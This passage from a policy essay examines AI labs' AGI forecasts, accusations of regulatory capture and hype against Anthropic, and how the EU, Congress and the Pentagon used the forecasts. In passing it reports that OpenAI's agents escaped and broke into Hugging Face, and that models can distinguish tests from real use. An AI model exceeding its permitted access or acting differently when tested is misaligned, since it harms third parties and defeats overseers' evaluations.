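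Amodei responded personally on December 7, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), reported that Amodei called the text an attempt to meet requests from congressional offices, not even a first draft of a full bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had made the text look like a complete bill and had written the pre-emption clause too broadly. He said he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) gives the same account.

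Amodei now says federal rules should mainly set a floor that states can exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which includes a translation of his post. The other lobbying he describes fits this position better than the draft does. He said Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than California's in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key role in passing one in Illinois. It would be odd for Anthropic to spend two years winning state laws if it wanted them overridden. But a congressional office that received the draft could not have known that Amodei had not read it, and could reasonably have taken it as the company's position.

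### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates, for instance by shutting out competitors. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting startups. In a 2023 critique of President Biden's executive order on AI, Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division, argued that regulating a technology before anyone knew what it would become would stifle innovation and hand the next computing platform to incumbents.

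The economic argument applies even if a large company sincerely supports a safety law, because the company would still gain if the law led a smaller competitor to give up. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, since a company needs lawyers, auditors and a testing team however many customers it has. If compliance cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on it, based on its third-quarter rate, while a startup with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%.

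A power to delay or block releases would hit developers of open-weight models harder than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Open-weight developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it, and they cannot take a model back if a regulator later objects. If fewer open models appeared, businesses that now use them for little or nothing would have to pay a frontier lab instead. 华尔街见闻 reported that some critics of Amodei's December post said his real aim was to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic commercially.

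Other requests would leave other people or companies worse off. Nvidia would lose sales to China under tighter chip controls. Authors and publishers would lose bargaining power under OpenAI's copyright proposal. If pre-emption replaced a strict state law with a weaker federal one, people in that state would lose protection. OpenAI noted in its submission that building new transmission lines involves agreeing on which customers will pay higher electricity bills.

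Short timelines make regulatory capture more likely. Legislators who think they have two years instead of twenty will be more inclined to use text that somebody has already written, and the companies have the most technical knowledge and the most lawyers to write it. Amodei, for example, said he personally wrote several possible structures for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, discussed them with its sponsors, drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor.

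### The charge of hype

Another criticism is that the forecasts are good advertising for the companies' software, which writes reports and computer code. Saying that a product might take over the world implies that it is extremely capable. Fortune noted in June that Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argues that descriptions of AI agents make them sound more mysterious than they are. He says an agent is an ordinary program that describes its goal and situation to a language model, asks what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. Millions of programmers use such agents, and he says nobody worries about coding agents going rogue in any alarming sense. In another essay, Newport calls superintelligence a fairy tale, though he thinks pursuing it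 can still do harm.

Newport's description of the loop is accurate and useful, but it does not show that agents are harmless. A simple program that carries out whatever a model suggests is only as safe as those suggestions. In at least one alarming case, OpenAI's agents escaped in the summer.

The two charges also need separate answers. If AGI is decades away, the companies are misleading people about the technology, whatever laws they support. But a law they helped write could protect them from competition even if AGI is two years away, so an official who is convinced by the forecasts still doesn't know whether the proposed rules are good.

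### How well do the replies work?

The companies' defenders point out that the rules would apply first to the companies proposing them. This is a good reply where a law exempts small firms. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup in the example above would not face them. Exemptions help open-weight developers less, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model may be too large to qualify. A rule that slows every frontier lab equally could also help the leading lab stay ahead.

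Some companies have also accepted harm to their business. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that the company also told investors to expect possible "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have given the Pentagon what it wanted. But Anthropic's principles about the use of AI are little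 evidence of whether a particular bill is fair to its rivals.

An AI company's forecast can serve its own interests and still be true, so governments should examine the evidence for it. That doesn't mean they should buy the company's products or let it write the regulations.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A company that believes its forecast should give much the same one to everybody. In 2025, what Anthropic and OpenAI told the White House differed slightly from what they told the public. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI *could* emerge *as soon as* late 2026 or 2027, but its public web page said it expected powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027", which is more confident and more precise. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, a newsletter written at the time, quoted the stronger version. OpenAI's public wording was weaker than its submission. It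 wrote to the White House about people's freedom to benefit from AGI, but on its website it changed this to "AI as it advances".

By 2026 the differences were larger. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. He has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most failures to control AI as ordinary engineering problems. He concluded that the company was playing down the danger to investors. Some of this is probably just how lawyers write. But if Amodei's warnings were only marketing, Anthropic would probably repeat them most loudly to the people buying its shares, and by Mowshowitz's account it did the reverse. The pattern fits a company that believes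 in the danger but doesn't want investors to dwell on it.

The leaked draft is more damaging because it lets readers compare what Anthropic asked for in private with what its chief executive was calling for in public. Critics found the private version weaker on pre-emption and on stopping dangerous models. Amodei says his staff went beyond what he intended, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

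Amodei has committed Anthropic to supporting mandatory testing, a required wait before a new model helps to build its successor, and a power to block unsafe releases, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states can exceed. A bill that did all this, exempted small developers and left stricter state laws alone would cost Anthropic money and give it little protection from competitors. If Congress takes up such a bill, lobbying hard for it or telling shareholders how many dollars of revenue the waiting period is expected to delay would be much better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than another forecast. If Anthropic backed the bill only after Congress added broad pre-emption of state laws, Sacks would have a stronger case than he had in 2025.

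## How have governments used the forecasts?

Politicians have cited the companies' forecasts to support policies that the companies wanted, and policies that would badly hurt them. Some politicians treat short timelines as a reason to regulate AI. Others treat them as a reason not to regulate it, because rules might let China build AGI first. Still others treat them as a reason to spend public money. Several of the speeches, transcripts and bills are public, so anyone can check how much the policy depended on the forecast.

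### "Next year" in Brussels

In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), said in Paris that "some expect" AI models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). By May, she no longer attributed this forecast to "some". She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

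She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had committed 90% of its spending from the start, and she cited AI, along with storms, floods and heatwaves, as something it could not plan for. The exact year hardly mattered to her argument, which was that expectations had moved by more than two decades within a single budget period.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, made a freedom of information request to find out where the forecast came from, according to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025). L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) reported that the Commission took about three months to reply. It cited its departments' professional knowledge, scientific literature and four people: Amodei, Altman, Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer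 scientist at the University of Montreal. The group later complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT, RTÉ reported.

In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the opening of their letter, in which they dismissed the executives' forecasts as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". In that opening, they named the three executives but not Bengio, the only person on the list who does not run a company that profits from the AI boom. Leaving him out made the Commission's evidence look worse than it was, though choosing three executives among four sources was still a poor selection.

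According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year, only observing that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. "We expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction on any ordinary reading, although "approach" is weaker than "reach".

The prediction has held up better than its critics expected. Within the year she named, unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, so it is hard to argue that such models do not even approach human reasoning, at least in mathematics. The scientists still had good reason to object to the Commission's method. It had adopted other people's forecast as its own, and when asked for evidence, it mostly named people who had made the forecast. But the scientists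 asked for too much when they contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", since nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive.

Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the forecasts were already shaping EU spending. They pointed out that the Commission, in its plan to make Europe an "AI continent", said the next frontier models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They counted the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity in five to seven years among the harms of hype. In Ireland, data centers already used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. Some of their other examples are less convincing. For instance, the Commission's in-house chatbot, which costs about €7 million over three years, is an ordinary office tool that it might have bought even without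 the AGI forecasts.

### One forecast at a congressional hearing

A month after the budget speech, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. He said it could be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He then asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially the intelligence services.

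Members and witnesses drew different conclusions from the prospect of very capable AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release AGI until it was known to be safe. He was drafting a bill that would require AGI to comply with the laws that apply to humans. Darin LaHood, a Republican, asked whether letting states regulate AI would hold America back. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, wanted to know more before judging that, but he had already warned that the US could lose to China if it let its fears slow it down.

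Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works on AI policy, tried to accommodate both sides. He said the US was in two races: a commercial and military one against China, and one in which humanity had to learn to control superintelligence before somebody built it. He wanted deregulation and faster deployment for the first, and a classified program to test for loss of control for the second. He thought thousands of state bills would slow American companies, but that sensible federal rules now could prevent an overreaction later, like the one he believed had followed a nuclear power accident.

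A short timeline strengthens both sides of this argument. If powerful AI is 18 months away, there is less time to make it safe and less time to recover from falling behind. The forecast is therefore a reason for legislators to act quickly, but it doesn't help them decide whether to prioritize safety or faster development.

### Quoting the builders against themselves

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has used the lab leaders' words to try to stop them building. In a Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), he read out a series of forecasts, including one from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders granted that the leaders might be exaggerating, but thought people should listen carefully.

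Sanders also used the companies' statements as evidence of what they want. OpenAI states in its charter that it aims to build systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Sanders asked what would happen to workers if it succeeded. This is a better use of the company's words than relying on its dates, because OpenAI is a good authority on its own aims even though it may be wrong about when it will achieve them.

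A month later Sanders put many of the same quotations into the findings of a bill, the opening part, which gives the reasons for the law. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products. The findings quote Musk, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, and give Musk's net worth as $826.6 billion.

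The findings are selective about the present, but they do record the important condition that Hassabis and Amodei attached to their support for slowing down, which is that others slow down too. Sanders would stop construction in the US before that condition was met, and would try to bring it about by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Readers who saw only the headline that lab leaders favored a pause might wrongly think the leaders had endorsed something close to his bill.

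### A committee for AGI

Congress has gone beyond quoting forecasts and required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI. Senator Mike Rounds proposed the committee in July 2025 in a bill titled *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The final version, which gave the committee the vaguer name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, became part of the annual defense policy law that December.

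AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text. Congress told the defense secretary to create the committee by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
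- analyze the forecast path of the technology over several time horizons;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against it;
- consider how people could override advanced AI in military use.

The Defense Department's steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The NDAA section that requires the committee defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) explains AGI with a definition from IBM.

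The committee expires on December 31, 2027, a schedule better suited to writing a report than to handling an emergency. If AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, as Hassabis now expects, the committee will already have closed unless Congress extends it in a later defense law.

*The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), found no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had set up the committee, though the law does not require it to announce this. They calculated that the committee, which Congress gave no staff or budget of its own, might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They thought its senior members might be tempted to delegate the work to people with less authority.

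In March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). Banks cited predictions that AI might soon match people at many tasks, including AI research. He asked the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, examine the country's security practices and look into what sabotage of frontier models might involve.

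Hegseth's own strategy, issued in January, prioritized speed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, he told the department in the memo to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A department can therefore make formal preparations for AGI while accepting more of the risk they are meant to reduce.

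### Washington's answer in September

By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for more government oversight. President Trump had heard the forecasts in person at the G7 lunch in June. On September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Democrats pressed for a stronger response but controlled neither the House nor the White House.

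The refusal did not follow party lines completely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had just opened an investigation into OpenAI, but he was responding to a break-in its agents had already carried out at Hugging Face. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". The article's two examples of quick bipartisan action, on the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19, fit his description because the damage was already visible when Congress acted.

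Some of the reluctance had little to do with AI, and a more convincing forecast would not have overcome it. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI. A bipartisan Senate group had recommended in 2024 that the US spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it.

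### Would ten years change the policy?

The test for the companies' requests also works for governments' policies. If a government would want the same policy even if AGI were ten years further away, the forecast was not the government's real reason for wanting it.

| Policy | How the forecast supports it | If AGI came ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible EU budget | Spend | Little change: disasters would still require it |
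| Tripling EU data center capacity | Spend | Ordinary demand might justify it, but perhaps more slowly |
| Blocking state AI laws | Do not regulate | The complaint about a patchwork of laws would remain |
| Chip controls on China | Win the race | The case based on AGI would be much weaker |
| Federal capacity to test models | Regulate | Still useful, but less urgent |
| Data center moratorium | Regulate | Worries about electricity and water would remain; the case for stopping at once would not |
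| Pentagon AGI committee | Prepare and compete | A body that closes in 2027 would make little sense |

The case for restricting chip sales to China depends on when AGI will arrive, more than most people in the debate acknowledge. If China could build AGI in two years, it might do so partly with chips that American companies sell it now. If AGI is twelve years away, those chips will be obsolete by then, since AI chips go out of date within several years, and Mahnken's warning that China would get better at making its own matters more. There would still be ordinary military reasons for the controls.

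A policy may be good even if it would be the same without the forecast. The EU may well need a flexible budget. But von der Leyen could have left AI out of the budget part of her speech without weakening it much, so the scientists' objection to her forecast is no reason to oppose the budget.

The test can also be too strict about precautions. A forecaster who moves her best guess from 2028 to 2038 may still see a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, and a government might reasonably prepare for that. The Pentagon committee takes little beyond senior officials' time, so even a small chance could justify it. Halting data center construction nationwide costs far more and needs stronger evidence.

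### Forming an independent view

When von der Leyen gave her budget speech, governments already had a better source than a list of chief executives. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and some 30 countries and the EU support, first appeared in January 2025. That edition gave no date for AGI and described experts as divided over whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Her argument for flexibility was based on uncertainty, so the report would have supported it at least as well as a forecast of "next year".

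Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own technical staff to test frontier models. In the US, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work, and Clark asked Congress to invest in it. These tests let a government check a company's claims about an existing model, but they do not directly show when AGI will arrive. To estimate that, officials need comparable results from many models over several years, as well as evidence about computing power and how much AI is speeding up research. They also have to judge how far the trend will continue, and forecasters outside government disagree about this.

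All of this work requires staff. The EU's AI Office has more than 140, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July 2026 Brussels announced another team of 38, as McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit for Congress, reports that in 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI officer, who oversees this work, down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to an under secretary.

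The steering committee's report to Congress is supposed to include an analysis of where the technology is heading. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, so the public should be able to see whether it made its own forecast or used one from the companies.

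## Should rules be written before the danger can be shown?

A government that trusted its own forecast would still have to decide when to act on it. It would have to guess at dangers nobody has seen if it wrote rules early, but if it waited for proof, so many businesses might depend on the technology that the government could no longer change much.

The British historian of science David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

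Governments do sometimes escape the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds many successes in forty years of regulation. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before regulating their emissions, but scientists understood the pollutants, and adequate controls eventually followed. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyze, but competent organizations ran a limited number of plants and standardized aircraft, with several layers of backup.

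Frontier AI is like nuclear power in that only a few companies train the most capable models. But AI also has all the features that, according to the article, make a risk hard to manage: new causes of harm, effects that depend on how people respond, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. Cleaning up late also works only if the damage is gradual and reversible.

The International AI Safety Report calls AI's version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". Its concern is that evidence about AI arrives more slowly than new capabilities, whereas Collingridge worried that technologies become harder to change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Companies also keep much of the evidence to themselves, and models can increasingly distinguish tests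 from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be impossible to reduce the risk at all.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to address Collingridge's dilemma, either by predicting a technology's possible futures early or by keeping regulation flexible enough to change as the technology develops. People who would act on the AI companies' forecasts are taking the first approach, while Anthropic's policy in 2025 relied on flexibility. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust the predictions and would prefer to help society withstand harm, whatever AI turns out to do.

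### Acting on the forecast

Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments must act fast and that the most important thing is to stop anyone from building it. He said governments can act now because the companies openly advertise superintelligence as their goal, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. If he is right about the danger, officials who wait for superintelligence to do harm before regulating it will act too late.

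*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for acting can weaken as evidence accumulates. A lockdown, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. A month later they know much more, but the lockdown may no longer work.

Demands for more evidence can also be a way of stalling. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Those examples show that an industry can exploit uncertainty, but not that every uncertain danger is real. Tobacco was already damaging people's health, whereas nobody has yet built superintelligence.

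Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe, but warns that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. The lab therefore works on some risks now and leaves others until it knows more about the capabilities involved. It expects to foresee those other risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research. That condition may not hold if AI is about to accelerate AI research, because work on capabilities could speed up more than work on safety.

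### Gathering evidence first

Anthropic's view changed between 2025 and 2026. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but it could not see what form these risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the main danger.

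Drawing on his experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, Amodei wrote that if a company sets a list of requirements for future models, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A law with these flaws would be much harder to rewrite than a company's policy.

Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. The disclosures were meant to show where the danger lay, so that legislators could then write stricter rules aimed at it. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for those stricter rules, largely because of what Claude Mythos Preview had shown about cybersecurity. He called for binding tests and a government power to block unsafe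 models.

Amodei's change of mind was reasonable, but the process he describes did not work quite as planned. The evidence he found most persuasive came from his own company's model. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that a developer could probably have released a similar model without warning and without breaking any law. Anthropic and its critics also had not agreed beforehand what evidence would justify moving to binding rules, so Amodei made that judgment himself, and anyone who disagreed had no shared test to appeal to.

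An if-then rule is meant to settle this in advance by pairing a condition that people can observe with a safeguard that takes effect when the condition is met. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must restrict access until it can show that its safeguards work. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can agree on such a rule, because it requires little of developers until the condition is met. The 2025 edition of the safety report distinguishes rules of this kind from those that make a developer show that a model is safe before releasing it. If the evidence is unclear, the developer can normally go ahead under an if-then rule but not under the other kind.

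An if-then rule depends on someone noticing that its condition has been met. It fails if a model behaves differently when tested, or if the harm follows the warning too quickly for anyone to respond. Bengio and colleagues found that several developers had voluntarily made if-then commitments, but that there was limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice.

Winter and Bullock offer the most thorough case for preparing now and regulating later. (Bullock is the LawAI researcher whose criticism of Anthropic drew a reply from Amodei in December.) They want governments to collect information from the labs, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, test models and help secure them against theft. All this takes years to set up, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock would hold off on restrictive rules because legislators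 predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately.

Governments should not spend almost without limit on preparation, as some people propose. Those people argue that even a 5% chance that a measure does some good would justify its cost many times over, but expert staff and legislators' time are scarce however much money there is, so one precaution can crowd out a better one.

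### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Businesses have to build products around a new capability, reorganize their work and learn to trust the results. In slides for a talk, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

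Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help to find out. They think it is similar to the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. They consider nuclear war different, because no amount of observation now would tell us whether one will happen in the next decade.

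They also doubt that a badly flawed system would ever get much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 counts against this argument, because they compromised another company before anyone stopped them. But OpenAI then paused some of its work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the result was far from catastrophic.

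They mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licenses or bans on open-weight models. Knowledge of how to build AI has already spread widely, and they argue that training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If a society relied on keeping AI scarce, a single leak could leave it with little defense.

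A year later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal doesn't have to reorganize a company before using a new tool. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and that although anyone could download these tools, software became safer because defenders used them too. They acknowledge that some of these transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

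They don't oppose every restriction, and they think testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that restricting access would give defenders at most a few months before similar capabilities became widely available. If so, the benefit of restricting access depends on how much a government can protect in those months.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic can show when these policies make sense. Suppose a rule costs society 10, in any unit, whether or not AGI arrives in the next few years. If AGI does arrive, it will cause a loss of 100 unless the rule is in place. If *p* is the probability of AGI, the rule prevents an expected loss of 100*p*. It is worth passing if:

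100*p* > 10, so *p* > 10%

Most recent forecasts of AGI by 2030 give probabilities well above this threshold, but the example assumes that AGI always does the damage. Someone who sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 10% chance that it would then cause this particular loss, should use 5% for *p* and reject the rule.

The government could instead wait until the danger is plain and pass the rule then. Suppose legislators take so long that 80 of the 100 is lost before the rule takes effect. A preparatory law would pay for expert staff, make companies report what they find, and have a stricter rule drafted in advance. It would cost 1 and let the government react sooner, so only 20 would be lost.

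| Policy | Total cost if AGI comes | Total cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at *p* = 1% | At 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pass the rule | 100 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Wait without preparing | 80 + 10 = 90 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 18 | 45 |
| Prepare, then pass the rule if needed | 1 + 10 + 20 = 31 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Pass the rule now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

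Preparing has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 1.7% and 30%. A minister who puts the probability at 3% and one who puts it at 25% would disagree about whether to pass the full rule now or wait, but both should vote for the preparatory law. At 20%, the law saves 11 compared with waiting unprepared, and 3 compared with passing the full rule immediately. The law helps most when *p* is about 11%, where the other two options have the same expected cost and are hardest to choose between. It then saves about 5.7 compared with either.

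The advantage of preparing over acting now shrinks if AI progress is very fast. If even a prepared government would lose 50 before its rule took effect, preparing would be better only when *p* is below 15%. The best argument for early rules on recursive self-improvement is that if AI takes over AI research, there may be little time between the first clear warning and the harm.

### What the example leaves out

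The example assumes that the rule works perfectly, but a rule written before anyone understands the danger probably won't. If it prevents only half the loss, it is worth passing only when *p* is above 20%, and preparing is better at every probability. If it prevents only a tenth, it is never worth passing. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, shows how quickly a rule can become outdated. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulator update such definitions. But this gives unelected officials more power over an important technology, and legislators may have added the $100 million limit to reassure startups that the bill would not cover them.

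A rule can also do far more harm than regulators expect. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats nuclear power as a success because it has killed so few people. Winter and Bullock think excessive regulation of it may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by keeping dirtier power stations running. Both could be right, since a rule can prevent nuclear accidents and still leave people breathing smoke from other plants. *Social Control of Technological Risks* itself cites an estimate that coal-fired power killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. If AI would speed up medical research, delaying it could do similar hidden harm.

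Some costs are political. If a rule shuts out competitors and this costs society another 5, the threshold for passing it rises from 10% to 15%. A government can also misuse the powers it takes. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions after years of argument, and encryption now protects online banking.

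Preparing for AGI may also distract from harms that are already happening. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent AI problems first. This is a good objection to a program that only makes sense if AGI is near, but it has less force against better security for hospitals, which attackers already threaten. Doubts about AGI don't justify ignoring present harms either. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, points out that the normal technology argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes or misinformation.

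Finally, a false alarm can make the next warning less believable. Suppose a government passes the rule, AGI doesn't come, and legislators then ignore a later warning at a cost of 20. The rule now costs 30 if AGI doesn't come, and it is worth passing only when *p* is above 25%. The government will lose more credibility if it said AGI would arrive by 2028 than if it described the rule as insurance against a one-in-five chance. The absence of AGI in 2029 wouldn't prove the second claim wrong, although opponents would probably say it did.

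Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole approach to AI policy. They argue that the probability of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, or calculated as a poker player calculates odds from the cards. The estimates are therefore personal judgments, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Nobody knows the size of the costs either, or even whether some policies would help or hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

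They are right that nobody should treat 20% as a measurement. But a government that declines to pick a number still has to choose a policy, and in the example, never passing the rule makes sense only if the probability is below 10%. The best response to their objection is to prefer policies that do well across a wide range of probabilities, which is close to what they recommend and call robustness. The preparatory law does far better by that standard than the full rule, although it would fail if the preparation did more harm than good.

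### Measures for short and long timelines

In July 2025 researchers from the two camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and to their surprise found none. They then published a joint essay. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agreed that:

- frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their models during and after training;
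- the law should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers;
- governments need technical experts who can follow the industry;
- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems;
- very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

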